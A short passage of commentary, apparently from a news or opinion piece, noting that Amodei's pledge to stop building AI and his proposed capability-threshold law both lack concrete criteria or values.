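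Optimists have the same difficulty. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't specify what would convince it. His proposed law would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for those thresholds. Until somebody sets them, a company can treat every incident as a problem that its next round of safety work will fix.
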